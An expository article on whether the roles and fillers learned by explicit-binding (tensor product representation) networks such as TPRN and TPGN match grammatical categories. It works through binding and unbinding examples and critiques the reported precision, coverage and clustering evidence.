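# Whether the roles and fillers learned by explicit-binding networks are interpretable

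## Roles, fillers and what the architecture fixes in advance

Explicit-binding networks are neural networks whose architecture includes an operation for attaching a piece of content, the filler, to a position or function, the role. In "Jay saw Kay", the word "Jay" is a filler and "subject" is its role. Most neural networks have no such operation. They turn a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and any grammatical information is usually spread over hundreds of entries that mean little individually. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers associated with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, many of them at Microsoft Research, built several networks with explicit binding, trained them on tasks such as answering questions and captioning images, and examined the roles the networks had learned. They reported that many roles matched grammatical categories or the parts of a formula, although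 the training data had no labels for these. Whether this makes the roles interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means and on how much of the structure was in place before training.

### The binding problem

The simplest way to encode a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. Addition ignores order, so "Jay saw Kay" and "Kay saw Jay" get the same encoding. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with this pair of sentences. The problem also arises in arithmetic. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, which contain the same symbols but have different values. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network keeps track of which content goes with which position.

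Giving every combination its own vector, one for Jay-as-subject and another for Jay-as-object, would separate the two sentences. But the number of vectors would then grow as the number of words times the number of grammatical slots, and nothing in them would record that both Jays are the same word. This objection appears in Zhang and McCoy (2026), *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

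Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave fillers and roles separate vectors and multiplied them together. For a structure with fillers f₁ to fₙ in roles r₁ to rₙ, the encoding is

```
T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ
```

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of the filler vector multiplied by every entry of the role vector. The sum of these tables is the tensor product representation, or TPR. For "Jay saw Kay" the TPR is J·r_subjᵀ + s·r_verbᵀ + K·r_objᵀ. Subtracting the TPR for "Kay saw Jay" leaves (J − K)(r_subj − r_obj)ᵀ, which is zero only if the two names have the same vector or the two roles do.

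Unbinding recovers a filler from the table. It needs a second set of vectors, the duals of the roles, such that rᵢ·uⱼ equals 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by uⱼ removes every term except the one for role j, leaving fⱼ. Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the role vectors in the structure are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

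### A worked example

Two-dimensional vectors allow only two independent roles, so we omit the verb for now. Let J = (1, 2) and K = (3, 1). Their sum without roles is (4, 3), regardless of who saw whom. We first use orthonormal roles (perpendicular and of length one), r_subj = (1, 0) and r_obj = (0, 1).

```
J·r_subjᵀ + K·r_objᵀ  =  | 1 0 |  +  | 0 3 |  =  | 1 3 |
                         | 2 0 |     | 0 1 |     | 2 1 |
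```

The columns of the table are the two fillers, and each role vector is also its own unbinding vector. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) returns (1, 2), which is Jay, and multiplying by (0, 1) returns Kay. "Kay saw Jay" would give the same columns in the opposite order.

Learned role vectors have no particular reason to be perpendicular. Keep (1, 0) for the subject and let the object role be (1, 1).

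```
J·r_subjᵀ + K·r_objᵀ  =  | 1 0 |  +  | 3 3 |  =  | 4 3 |
                         | 2 0 |     | 1 1 |     | 3 1 |
```

Now multiplying by the subject's own role vector returns (4, 3), or Jay plus Kay, the mixture that binding was meant to prevent. Smolensky calls this intrusion. In his formula, unbinding role i with rᵢ itself also returns the filler of role j, with relative weight (rᵢ·rⱼ)/(rᵢ·rᵢ), which is 1 here. Unbinding with the dual vector removes the intrusion. The subject's dual is (1, −1), because its product with (1, 0) is 1 and its product with (1, 1) is 0. Multiplying the table by (1, −1) gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), exactly Jay. The object's dual is (0, 1), which returns (3, 1), or Kay. Fillers can therefore be recovered exactly from overlapping roles as long as the unbinding vectors take the overlap into account.

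With the verb included, the sentence has three roles, which can't be linearly independent in two dimensions. If the subject and object roles are perpendicular again and the verb's role is their sum, (1, 1), the table for the whole sentence reduces to (J + s)·r_subjᵀ + (K + s)·r_objᵀ. Adding any vector to both names and subtracting it from the verb leaves the table unchanged, so no linear operation can recover the three fillers in general. Huang and colleagues mention the usual fallback, the pseudo-inverse, which yields the closest available substitute for the duals. For the subject here, that substitute is (2/3, −1/3), and applying it to the table gives two thirds of Jay plus a third of "saw" minus a third of Kay.

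That result is poor, but two dimensions are a hard test. Smolensky's short early account of the method, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, describes a gradual loss of distinctness as the number of filled roles approaches the number of role dimensions. A network that only has to distinguish Jay from the other words in a fixed vocabulary can also tolerate some contamination. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding often stays highly accurate in practice even without linear independence.

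### Letting training pick the roles

In the original theory, a person chooses the roles. This is easy for numbers. In 985, for example, one can assign a vector in advance to each of the hundreds, tens and ones places. Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, but they judge it infeasible to design all the roles for language by hand, because those roles would have to cover tense, the relations between a verb and its arguments, and much more.

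A role dictionary is a fixed-size set of role vectors that start without meaning and are trained along with the network's other weights. In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) gave their question-answering network, TPRN, a dictionary of 20 role vectors and another of 100 filler vectors, which they call "symbols". Each vector has ten entries. For every word, the network computes 20 role weights from the word and from its encoding of the previous word. The word's role vector is the weighted sum of the dictionary's role vectors, a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a₂₀r₂₀. The network computes the filler vector in the same way from a separate set of 100 weights, and the outer product of the role and filler vectors encodes the word.

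This is soft selection, and the softness matters for anyone who wants to read the result. A word might take 0.9 of role 9 and 0.1 of role 17, and its role vector would then match no entry in the dictionary. To discourage such blends Palangi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective, applied to the role weights and the filler weights alike:

```
Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)²  +  (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²
```

The penalty is zero when one weight is 1 and all the others are 0 (a one-hot pattern). It is about 0.05 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.375 for an even split between two roles. But the penalty is multiplied by only 0.00001 in the objective and applies only during training, so nothing forces the finished network to choose a single role. The designers intended this because they hoped to get the advantages of discrete symbols without the rigidity. Jiang and colleagues, whose summarisation network has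 50 role vectors in every layer, observed that most of its selections were close to one-hot.

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) gives one measure of how much the weaker roles in a blend matter. Its analysis tool, ROLE, uses a role dictionary and learns to imitate the encodings of an ordinary network. When given ROLE's imitations, that network produced the right output 94.83% of the time with blended roles, but 81.71% with only the strongest role from each blend. Much of the loss seems to come from changing the method after training, since a version trained afresh on single roles reached 92.44%. Still, in the tool as first trained, the smaller weights affected the output, and a label such as "this word has role 9" leaves them out.

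### How much structure is built in

"Explicit binding" covers designs that guarantee rather different things.

TPRN is the strictest architecture because it always encodes a word as the outer product of a role vector and a filler vector, regardless of training. Its twenty role vectors have only ten entries each, so they cannot be linearly independent. This does little harm because each word has its own matrix containing a single role-filler pair, which leaves no sum to separate. If a word has a role at all, one can identify it by looking up the weights.

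The captioning network TPGN guarantees much less. To produce each word, it multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is the unbinding operation, but both come from ordinary recurrent subnetworks with no constraint on their values. Huang and colleagues call the design "TPR-capable" and do not claim to prove that the learned matrices are TPRs. Writing a matrix as a sum of outer products would not show that it is one, since this can be done for any matrix. A genuine TPR scheme would reuse the same role and filler vectors from one caption to the next. The analyst also sees only the unbinding vectors, each of which depends on the whole set of roles. In the worked example, the subject's unbinding vector changed from (1, 0) to (1, −1) because the object's role had changed, even though the subject's role had not.

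The TP-Transformer, a network for mathematics problems, uses a weaker form of binding. In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) multiply filler and role entry by entry, which keeps only the diagonal of the outer-product table and saves a great deal of computation. With the perpendicular roles from before, "Jay saw Kay" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "Kay saw Jay" becomes (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2). The results still distinguish the two orders, but the fillers cannot be recovered exactly, because two numbers cannot hold the four that J and K contain. Schlag and colleagues argue that the network can learn to transform its vectors beforehand so that the diagonal keeps as much information as possible, and they expect the full product to improve both performance and interpretability once computers can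 handle it. Their network also computes a new role vector at each position instead of choosing from a role dictionary, so an analyst has no list of roles to inspect until they group the vectors into clusters.

These choices can be mixed. Jiang and colleagues restore the dictionary, keep the entry-by-entry multiplication, and add the unbound filler back to the product, so the network also passes on a word's content without a role attached.

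### Form and meaning

Palangi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining neural networks to the fact that the networks compute with continuous numbers, while people explain things using relatively discrete concepts and the relations between them. They reasoned that if a network's internal representations were close to discrete structures, this mismatch would shrink, and people might be able to understand the categories and relations inside. Before looking at what the network had learned, they predicted that fillers would carry word meanings and roles would carry something like grammatical functions. A companion abstract by Palangi, Huang and colleagues (2017), *Grammatically-Interpretable Learned Representations in Deep NLP Models*, adds that making TPRN interpretable did not reduce its performance.

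The architecture specifies only that there are roles, 20 of them in TPRN, and that each combines with a filler by multiplication. Training determines what each role stands for, and Palangi and colleagues state that the slots have "no meaning prior to training". A role's number is the index of a column in a matrix, so shuffling the columns together with the weights that select them would not change what the network computes. In Smolensky's 1990 theory, by contrast, one first defines what it is for a filler to occupy a given role, such as being the third letter of a string, and then picks a vector for that role.

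The architecture does not require the words that select role 9 to share a property that a linguist would recognise, nor does it keep grammar in the roles and vocabulary in the fillers. TPRN computes both sets of weights from the same two inputs, so either set could carry some of the information meant for the other. Palangi and colleagues were optimistic because a network that handles language well should pick up the regularities that linguists have catalogued. That is a reasonable expectation, but whether it holds depends on training and data, and only inspection of the trained network can settle it.

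The tensor product representation (TPR) has also turned out to be less unusual than it seemed in 2017. McCoy and colleagues found that TPRs, after a linear transformation, closely approximate encodings in seven large language models, none of which has a built-in role dictionary. The advantage of a network like TPRN is that an analyst knows where to look to see which words select which role.

"Interpretable" can then mean at least five things, and a network could pass on one and fail on another:

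- The words that select a role belong mostly to one known category, and most words of that category select the role.
- Role vectors carry function and filler vectors carry content, without much leakage between them or between one role and the next.
- No rival assignment of roles describes the same encodings equally well.
- Changing a word's role inside the network changes the output in the way that the role's label predicts.
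- The role had its meaning by design, before training, and did not get its name from someone who inspected the results.

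## Agreement with grammatical categories

The claim that learned roles match grammar goes back to TPRN, a question-answering network that Palangi and colleagues trained on SQuAD. SQuAD contains more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles, and the network has to find the stretch of text in the article that answers each one. When Palangi and colleagues examined which words selected which role in the trained network, they matched one role to determiners (words such as "the" and "a"), another to verbs and adjectives, and another to plurals.

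### How TPRN encodes a word

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) described BiDAF, the network that TPRN modifies. Its first two layers give each word a vector, using the word's letters and GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors. The third layer is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words in order and adjusts each word's vector to its context. Later layers compare the question with the passage and pick out the answer. Palangi and colleagues replaced the LSTM in the third layer with role-filler binding and kept the rest.

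The new layer encodes the word at position t as

```
v(t) = (S a_S)(R a_R)ᵀ = S (a_S a_Rᵀ) Rᵀ
```

The columns of S and R are the filler and role vectors, and a_S and a_R are the word's weights on them. The role weights come from

```
a_R = σ(W·w(t) + U·v(t−1) + b)
```

where w(t) is the word's own vector, v(t−1) is the encoding of the previous word, and training sets W, U and b. The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It acts on each role separately, so the 20 weights need not add up to 1, and a word can have high weights on several roles or on none. Only the small training penalty described earlier favours a single choice.

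An analyst reads the product a_S a_Rᵀ, a table of 100 rows and 20 columns, but the later layers receive only v(t), which has 100 numbers instead of the table's 2,000. Because the 20 role vectors lie in a ten-dimensional space, many different sets of role weights produce the same role vector, and the differences between those sets don't affect the rest of the network.

The architecture also does little to make the roles grammatical functions. TPRN's state at each word is a single binding, as *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations* (2018) points out, so the network does not need roles to keep Jay and Kay separate. A role in TPRN is more like a second label on the word, alongside its filler, and "plural" or "determiner" would serve as well as "subject".

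### When a word counts as having a role

Because the weights are graded, deciding whether a word has a role requires a rule. Palangi and colleagues rescale each word's 20 weights so that their squares add up to 1, and count the word as having role k if its rescaled weight on that role exceeds a threshold, which differs from role to role. They call the thresholds "appropriate" but do not explain how they set them.

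The threshold for role 9 is 0.65. A word that splits its weight evenly between role 9 and one other role has 0.71 on each, so it passes. If it splits its weight evenly between role 9 and two others, it has 0.58 on each and fails. The threshold for role 10 is only 0.25. A word with equal weights on all 20 roles would have 0.22 on each, so a word needs only slightly more than an equal share of role 10 to pass.

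Two numbers then describe how well a role fits a category:

```
precision = share of the words selecting the role that belong to the category
coverage  = share of the words in the category that select the role
```

A role's precision and coverage can differ greatly. A role that picked out only the word "an" would have perfect precision for determiners but very low coverage. Raising the threshold generally improves precision but lowers coverage, so a figure for one threshold is only one point on the precision-coverage curve.

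### The roles with grammatical names

Role 9 is the closest match to a grammatical category. Determiners make up 96% of the words assigned to it, and 70% of all occurrences of "a", "an" and "the" are assigned to it. The second figure covers only articles, not other determiners. The rate is 76% for "the", 52% for "an", 46% for "a" and 36% for "its", which Palangi and colleagues count as a determiner. These figures imply that "the" makes up roughly 85% of the articles in role 9, so "usually the word 'the'" would describe the role almost as well as "determiner" does.

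Role 17 goes mostly to predicates, the semantic category that covers both verbs and adjectives. In "the girl runs" and "the tall girl", for example, "runs" and "tall" both describe the girl. Of the words with role 17, 82% are verbs or adjectives (the role's precision), but only 4% of verbs have this role. Palangi and colleagues do not report what share of adjectives have it, or which roles the other 96% of verbs have.

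Neither precision figure comes with a base rate, the share of all words in the questions that belong to the category. If a quarter of the words were verbs or adjectives, a role assigned to words at random would have a precision of 25%, and 82% would be a little over three times as good. If the share were 40%, 82% would be about twice as good. Both matches are probably better than chance, since determiners make up far less than 96% of English text, but the size of the effect is unknown.

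In Palangi and colleagues' comparison of singular and plural forms, every occurrence of "area" has a weight below 0.25 on role 10, and every occurrence of "areas" has a weight above 0.25. Plural pronouns also have higher average weights than singular ones, with 0.4 for "they" and 0.6 for "them", compared with 0.1 for "he" and "him". The authors say that the difference is visible only when one looks at particular words, which suggests that the weight also varies between words for reasons unrelated to number.

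Role 6 is their candidate for the distinction between subjects and objects. In English, only pronouns change form to mark this distinction, so they compared "he" with "him" and "they" with "them". Role 6 had a high weight for 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", against 1 of 27 for "him" and none of 34 for "them". The separation is good within each pair, but no single cut-off defines a subject role. "High" means above 0.52 for the first pair and above 0.18 for the second, so a "him" at 0.4 counts as an object while a "they" at 0.2 counts as a subject.

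Role 1 covers word sequences such as "how many teams" and "what kind of buildings". Palangi and colleagues interpret these as a question word plus the property that the answer must have, which is useful to a question-answering network. The sequences run from the question word to roughly the first content word after it, so they also include "what was the American" and "which logo was", which are not phrases in any standard grammar. Palangi and colleagues do not report general precision or coverage for this role.

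### "Doctor Who" and the Stanford tagger

Palangi and colleagues used SQuAD's many questions about the television series *Doctor Who* to compare TPRN with the Stanford tagger, a standard program that labels parts of speech. "Doctor Who" is a proper noun in "Doctor Who travels", but they argue that it must be a common noun in "does the first Doctor Who see", because there have been several Doctors. They found that TPRN assigns role 7 to the common-noun uses and not to the others. If role 7 is taken to mark common nouns, TPRN makes 7 errors in 185 cases and the tagger makes 46.

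The tagger is a weak baseline here. Of the 185 cases, 167 are proper nouns, so a rule that always answers "proper noun" makes 18 errors. TPRN still does better than that rule, and it does so on a phrase whose words stay the same, which makes this some of the best evidence in the paper. It is less clear what role 7 responds to. The analysis uses the half of the network that reads from left to right. When that half reaches "Doctor" in "the first Doctor Who serial" or "does the first Doctor Who see", it has not yet read "serial" or "see", the words that show whether "Doctor" is a proper noun. Its role weights can only reflect cues from earlier in the question. The paper also does not report whether ordinary common nouns select role 7.

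The tagger labels "Who" in the name "Doctor Who" as a question word all 167 times. TPRN does not assign role 1 to it in 81% of these cases, but does assign role 1 to all 30 actual question words in the same sentences. In the other 19%, an earlier question word starts a run of role 1 that continues through the name. TPRN does distinguish the name from a question word, but this is easy for a network whose weights depend on the previous word, because "Who" directly after "Doctor" is nearly always part of the name.

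The phrase "to Doctor Who" provides almost no evidence that TPRN identifies verbs better than the tagger does. The tagger labeled "Doctor" a verb in four of the phrase's five occurrences, whereas TPRN gave it almost no weight on role 17, the predicate role. But 96% of actual verbs do not select role 17 either. If "Doctor" behaved like a typical verb, all five occurrences would still miss the role about 82% of the time (0.96⁵).

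### What the fillers picked up

Palangi and colleagues expected fillers to carry word meanings. For each of the 120,950 words in the validation set, they found the dictionary entry closest in direction to the word's filler vector. They then read the top words for each entry.

Symbol 27 looks like "occupation". Seven of its 11 words are occupations, including "printmaker", "composer" and "chemist", and the other four are "who", "Whose", "how" and "strict". Symbol 6 looks like "geopolitical unit". Its list includes Australia, Belgium, Scotland and many other places, but also "flexibility" and "freedom", and its top word is "abolished". The authors give symbol 2 as an example with no identifiable meaning. Its 14 words include "wrong", "God" and "happens", but seven of them ("phrase", "mean", "call", "nickname", "spelled", "name" and "defines") relate to naming and meaning, so a generous reader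 could have labelled this symbol too. Without a rule for what counts as coherent, the distinction between symbol 6 and symbol 2 depends on the reader's judgment.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017), has fuller lists. Symbol 29 is the "month of the year" symbol, and ten of the twelve months select it at least some of the time. The rates are very uneven:

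| Month | Share selecting symbol 29 |
|---|---|
| March, June | 100% |
| April, October | 71% |
| August, November | 60% |
| February | 50% (100% for "Feb") |
| July | 44% |
| January | 29% |
| December | 25% |
| May, September | 0% |

Some of these percentages may be based on only a few words, since two out of seven is 29% and five out of seven is 71%. The 30 words closest to the symbol include only two months, "March" and "Feb". Seventeen are years, and others include "kilometre", "slavery" and "Rhine". "Date" might be a better name, except that symbol 61 also covers years.

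The symbols match grammatical categories better for some common words. The network selects symbol 11 for between 86% and 100% of the occurrences of "was", "is", "be" and "being". It also distinguishes meanings of "who", selecting symbol 52 for all 1,062 uses as a main question word and symbol 98 for 126 of 169 uses in a name. The match is weaker for the third meaning, as in "the actor who". Palangi and colleagues assign this meaning to symbol 25, but the network selects that symbol for only 14 of 45 occurrences and selects symbol 98 for 26.

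Similar grouping also appears without explicit binding. Seo and colleagues had already examined the ordinary LSTM layer that TPRN replaces. In that layer, the nearest neighbours of "January" are other months, and those of "who" include "whose", "person" and "John". The layer also separates the two uses of "May". The months cluster even in the word vectors that enter the layer. TPRN receives the same kinds of vectors, so it does not have to learn from question answering alone that March resembles June. TPRN was given no grammatical labels, but GloVe vectors already carry a good deal of information about which words behave alike. TPRN adds a numbered list of entries in which an analyst can look up a word.

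### How much the word alone explains

Most words have a usual part of speech, so a role can agree with grammar simply by responding to particular words. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured tagging accuracy on newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. Giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data, regardless of context, was right 89.9% of the time. Their best trained network reached 97.0%. A classifier trained to predict tags from the output of an LSTM with random, untrained weights reached 93.8%.

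The untrained network's score came from the classifier, which could memorise words and their neighbours. With only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network fell to about 75%, while predicting from the word alone gave 81.8% and the best trained network stayed near 95%. Context matters much more for tags that describe a word's place in the larger sentence structure, where the word alone gave 71.6% and the best network 93.1%. Parts of speech are therefore an easy test of whether a network has learned grammar.

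*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check on probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's vectors. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probe to predict it. Since the tags mean nothing, any success must come from memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on real tags is weak evidence about the vectors. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

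*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this method because random tags remove the ambiguity of real language. For example, "love" gets one fixed tag, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the random task is then a lookup table, which makes the task a poor imitation of tagging. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

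TPRN avoids part of this problem because Palangi and colleagues read the role weights directly instead of training a classifier. They used only one adjustable threshold per role, which left very little room for memorisation in the reading itself. This is an advantage of explicit binding, but the roles themselves could still be lists of words. The word's own vector enters the formula for the role weights through W. If U were zero, context would have no effect and every word would have fixed role weights, but determiners could still share a role.

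A direct test would find each word's most common role in half of the questions and use it to predict roles in the other half. Palangi and colleagues do not report such a test, but their counts allow a rougher comparison with a rule that ignores context and gives every occurrence of a word, regardless of capitalization, the answer that is most often right for that word.

| Distinction | Cases | TPRN's errors | Errors of the word-only rule |
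|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or object: "he", "him", "they", "them" | 262 | 14 | 0 |
| Common or proper noun: "Doctor" in "Doctor Who" | 185 | 7 | 18 |
| Three meanings of "who" (fillers) | 1,276 | 74 | 214 |

The pronoun test cannot show that role 6 tracks subjects, because subject pronouns such as "he" and "they" are spelled differently from their object forms. A role that responded only to those two words would have scored perfectly. The comparison of "area" with "areas" has the same flaw. A better test would be to take words that are spelled the same whether or not they are subjects, such as "it" or names like Jay and Kay, and check whether role 6 rises when they are subjects.

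In the other two rows, the word stays the same but its use changes, and TPRN clearly beats the word-only rule. Role 9 also depends on context to some extent, since it covers 76% of the occurrences of "the", and a fixed list of words would cover all or none. So the roles are more than word lists. But Palangi and colleagues don't say what distinguishes the 76% from the rest, and the clearest evidence for sensitivity to context comes from a few words, many of them in questions about one television series.

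### An approximate match, in one network

Palangi and colleagues claimed only an approximate match with linguistic concepts, and they say explicitly that role 9 need not be the only role for determiners. A category could reasonably be spread over several roles, perhaps because the network draws distinctions that help it answer questions but do not appear in grammar books. Low coverage by one role would then not be a failure. This argument is reasonable for the 70% coverage of articles, but it is harder to accept for the 4% coverage of verbs without knowing which roles take the other verbs and whether those roles also make sense. Judging even an approximate match also requires the missing base rates.

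They interpret six of the 20 roles (1, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 17), and the interpretation of role 7 concerns a single phrase. The functions of the other 14 are unknown. The interpretations cover only how the left-to-right half of the network encodes the words of the questions, although the same weights also process the passages. Choosing which roles to present after looking at all of them makes the matches look better than they would in a random sample.

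The authors also don't report retraining the network from a different random start. The role numbers would certainly change, but it would be useful to know whether a role for determiners appears every time. They hoped it would, by analogy with good vision networks, which tend to learn similar early representations of images, but they tested this prediction about many networks on only one.

### The price in accuracy

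The abstract of the published paper says that "no performance penalty need be paid" for interpretability. Palangi and colleagues support this with a network that has 600 symbols, 100 roles and an LSTM-like gating mechanism that rescales the binding layer's output. Their interpretations of the roles and symbols come from a smaller network, with 100 symbols and 20 roles. The paper states both configurations, but a reader of the abstract would assume that one network was both accurate and interpretable.

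SQuAD answers are scored by exact match, the percentage that are identical to a human answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlap. The larger network compares with BiDAF as follows.

| Network | Validation (exact / F1) | Test (exact / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| TPRN, 600 symbols and 100 roles | 63.8 / 74.4 | 66.6 / 76.3 |
| BiDAF, as rerun by Palangi and colleagues | 62.8 / 73.5 | 67.1 / 76.8 |
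| BiDAF, as reported by Seo and colleagues | 67.7 / 77.3 | 68.0 / 77.3 |

TPRN scores about a point higher than the rerun of BiDAF on the validation set and half a point lower on the test set, so the two are roughly equal. But the rerun did much worse on the validation set than BiDAF's designers had reported. TPRN trails their figures by 3.9 points of exact match on the validation set and 1.4 on the test set.

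The earlier version of the paper reports the loss of accuracy more directly, because in it Palangi and colleagues scored the same small network that they interpreted. It reached 65.34 exact match and 74.86 F1, compared with 68.0 and 77.3 for BiDAF, and in the abstract they describe "a cost of only a few percentage-point reduction in accuracy". That is a modest loss for a network one can partly read, and these are the scores to consider alongside the interpretations. The larger network made up some of the difference, but it has five times as many roles, which the paper does not interpret. They might divide grammar more finely or scatter each category over more entries.

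## Roles that mix position, category and word identity

TPRN assigns role 17 to both verbs and adjectives, which lowers the role's precision as a verb category, and it assigns most verbs other roles, which lowers coverage. Roles can also fail to match a grammatical category in ways that these two measures don't detect. The captioning network TPGN is useful for finding such mismatches because its paper breaks down which words each group of roles produces.

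### Four kinds of entanglement

Roles and fillers are entangled when they don't carry separate information. Two roles are also entangled when they overlap. Entanglement can happen in four ways.

| Kind | Example | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared role: one role serves several categories | "runs" and "tall" both take role 4 | Low precision for any single category |
| Split category: several roles serve one category | "the" takes role 2 at the start of a sentence and role 9 elsewhere | Low coverage by each role |
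| Telltale role: the role identifies the word that fills it | "dog" takes role 5 and "cat" takes role 6 in the same sentence frame | The role predicts the word better than its category and position do |
| Blended role: the network uses a mixture and no single role | "light" takes half of a noun role and half of an adjective role | The largest role weight is well below 1 |

A shared role or a split category may be harmless. If two roles are both used for determiners, an analyst can give them the same name. Blends are harder to deal with, as the analysis tool ROLE showed when it lost accuracy with single roles.

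Roles that reveal which word fills them undermine the purpose of binding. Roles are useful because "dog" and "cat" can fill the same one, so whatever the network learns about subjects applies to both. Roles that reveal the word are also hard to spot. Suppose the role vector is (1, 0.2) whenever the word is "dog", (1, −0.2) whenever it is "cat", and (−1, 0) for every verb. A clustering algorithm would group the first two vectors and separate the third, giving a pure noun cluster and a pure verb cluster, even though the second entry still identifies the animal.

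### How TPGN produces a word

TPGN first turns an image into a matrix. At each step t it computes a new version of the matrix, S_t, together with an unbinding vector u_t, and multiplies them:

```
f_t = S_t u_t
```

The result, f_t, is the filler vector. The network compares it with the vectors of the 8,791 words in its vocabulary to choose the next word, which becomes part of the input for the following step.

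Huang and colleagues do not claim that S_t is a true TPR, so they study the unbinding vectors instead, reasoning that an unbinding vector has the same meaning as the role it unbinds. Their network's captions score slightly higher than those of the LSTM baseline they rebuilt, with a BLEU-4 score (a measure of overlap with human captions) of 0.305 against 0.292.

Huang and colleagues first took the unbinding vectors for 1,000 words from the captions of test images. A standard parser assigned 17 parts of speech to these words. They report that they could divide the vector space into 17 regions in which, on average, 76.3% of the words had the same part of speech. Because 360 of the 1,000 words were nouns, the average for random regions would be somewhat over 36%. The improvement is large, but they don't explain how they drew the regions, and regions drawn using the part-of-speech labels would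 score higher than regions found without them.

The next analysis avoids that problem. Huang and colleagues ran k-means, a clustering algorithm that uses no labels, on about 1.2 million unbinding vectors from captions of the training images. With two clusters, the vectors in one mostly generated nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives, and those in the other mostly generated verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. On captions for 5,000 test images, this division held for 96% to 98% of nouns, pronouns, articles, verbs, and prepositions and conjunctions, but for 88% of adjectives and only 8 of 13 adverbs (61.5%). The first word of a caption is an exception, since it is always a determiner but its vector sometimes falls in the second cluster.

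Across all the categories, the counts give an overall rate of 96%. Calling every word noun-like would be right 70% of the time, so the split is real and quite sharp. What the split represents is less certain. Captions such as "a man standing in a room with a suitcase" have a very regular order, in which a noun or an adjective follows an article and an article usually follows a preposition. Much of the noun/verb distinction could therefore come from the previous word alone, which TPGN receives as input. Guessing the cluster from the previous word would be a more demanding baseline than 70%, but the paper does not include it.

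### Ten clusters, read by hand

With ten clusters the picture is messier. Huang and colleagues inspected the first 100 captions by hand and found the following proportions.

| Cluster | Words it generates |
|---|---|
| 2 | First word of the caption (100%) |
| 3 | Second word of the caption (100%) |
| 7 | Nouns 88%, adjectives 9% |
| 9 | Determiners 90%, nouns 10% |
| 4 | Spatial prepositions 72%, other prepositions 19% |
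| 0 | Prepositions 64%, full stops 16%, verbs 14% |
| 6 | Prepositions 59%, full stops 14% |
| 1 | Nouns 54%, determiners 43% |
| 5 | Determiners 50%, nouns 19%, prepositions 15% |
| 8 | Verbs 37%, prepositions 36%, full stops 20% |

Clusters 2 and 3 correspond only to position. Cluster 2 generates every first word and nothing else, and cluster 3 does the same for second words. These are the cleanest roles in the analysis, but any other result was unlikely at the first step because the previous word is always a start marker, the state of the unbinding subnetwork is always zero, and only the image differs between captions. At the second step, the previous word is always the determiner that opened the caption.

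The other eight clusters follow grammar to varying degrees. Cluster 8 contains verbs and prepositions in almost equal numbers. Prepositions are spread over several clusters, dominating three and making up over a third of a fourth. Determiners are split by position. The "a" in "a man" comes from cluster 2 and the "a" in "a room" comes from a different cluster, although the two are grammatically the same. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a hybrid of positional and grammatical roles. That description is fair, but an analyst could not have predicted which distinctions would follow position and which would follow grammar.

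There is also a problem with taking these clusters as the roles of a TPR at all. "A man standing in a room with a suitcase" has two nouns after the opening words. If both had the single role "noun", their bindings would merge:

```
room·r_nounᵀ + suitcase·r_nounᵀ = (room + suitcase)·r_nounᵀ
```

Unbinding the noun role would then return the sum of "room" and "suitcase", without indicating which comes first. Huang and colleagues suggest separate slots for the first and second noun of such a phrase, but none of their ten cluster labels distinguishes them. TPGN can avoid the ambiguity by rewriting S_t so that "suitcase" is absent when the network should produce "room", or by using different unbinding vectors within the noun cluster. Either way, the network depends on information that the label "noun" leaves out.

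### Would an ordinary LSTM show the same clusters?

TPGN computes each unbinding vector from the state of an LSTM:

```
u_t = tanh(W_u p_t)
```

Here p_t is the LSTM's state, a vector of 25 numbers, and W_u is a matrix that is fixed after training, so the 625 entries of u_t contain no information beyond those 25 numbers. In effect, Huang and colleagues clustered the states of a small recurrent network that helps to choose the next word. Any network that does this job well has to distinguish contexts that call for a verb from contexts that call for a noun, whether or not it has an unbinding operation.

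TPGN's unbinding vectors could cluster by part of speech even if the network had no roles in any useful sense. Suppose, for example, that S_t were the identity matrix at every step, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. Then f_t would equal u_t, and the unbinding vector itself would have to specify the word. The unbinding vectors would probably still cluster by part of speech, because TPGN's word vectors come from GloVe and already reflect grammar. The clustering results don't rule out this case, although TPGN is unlikely to have learned anything so extreme, since its matrices depend on the image and on the words so far.

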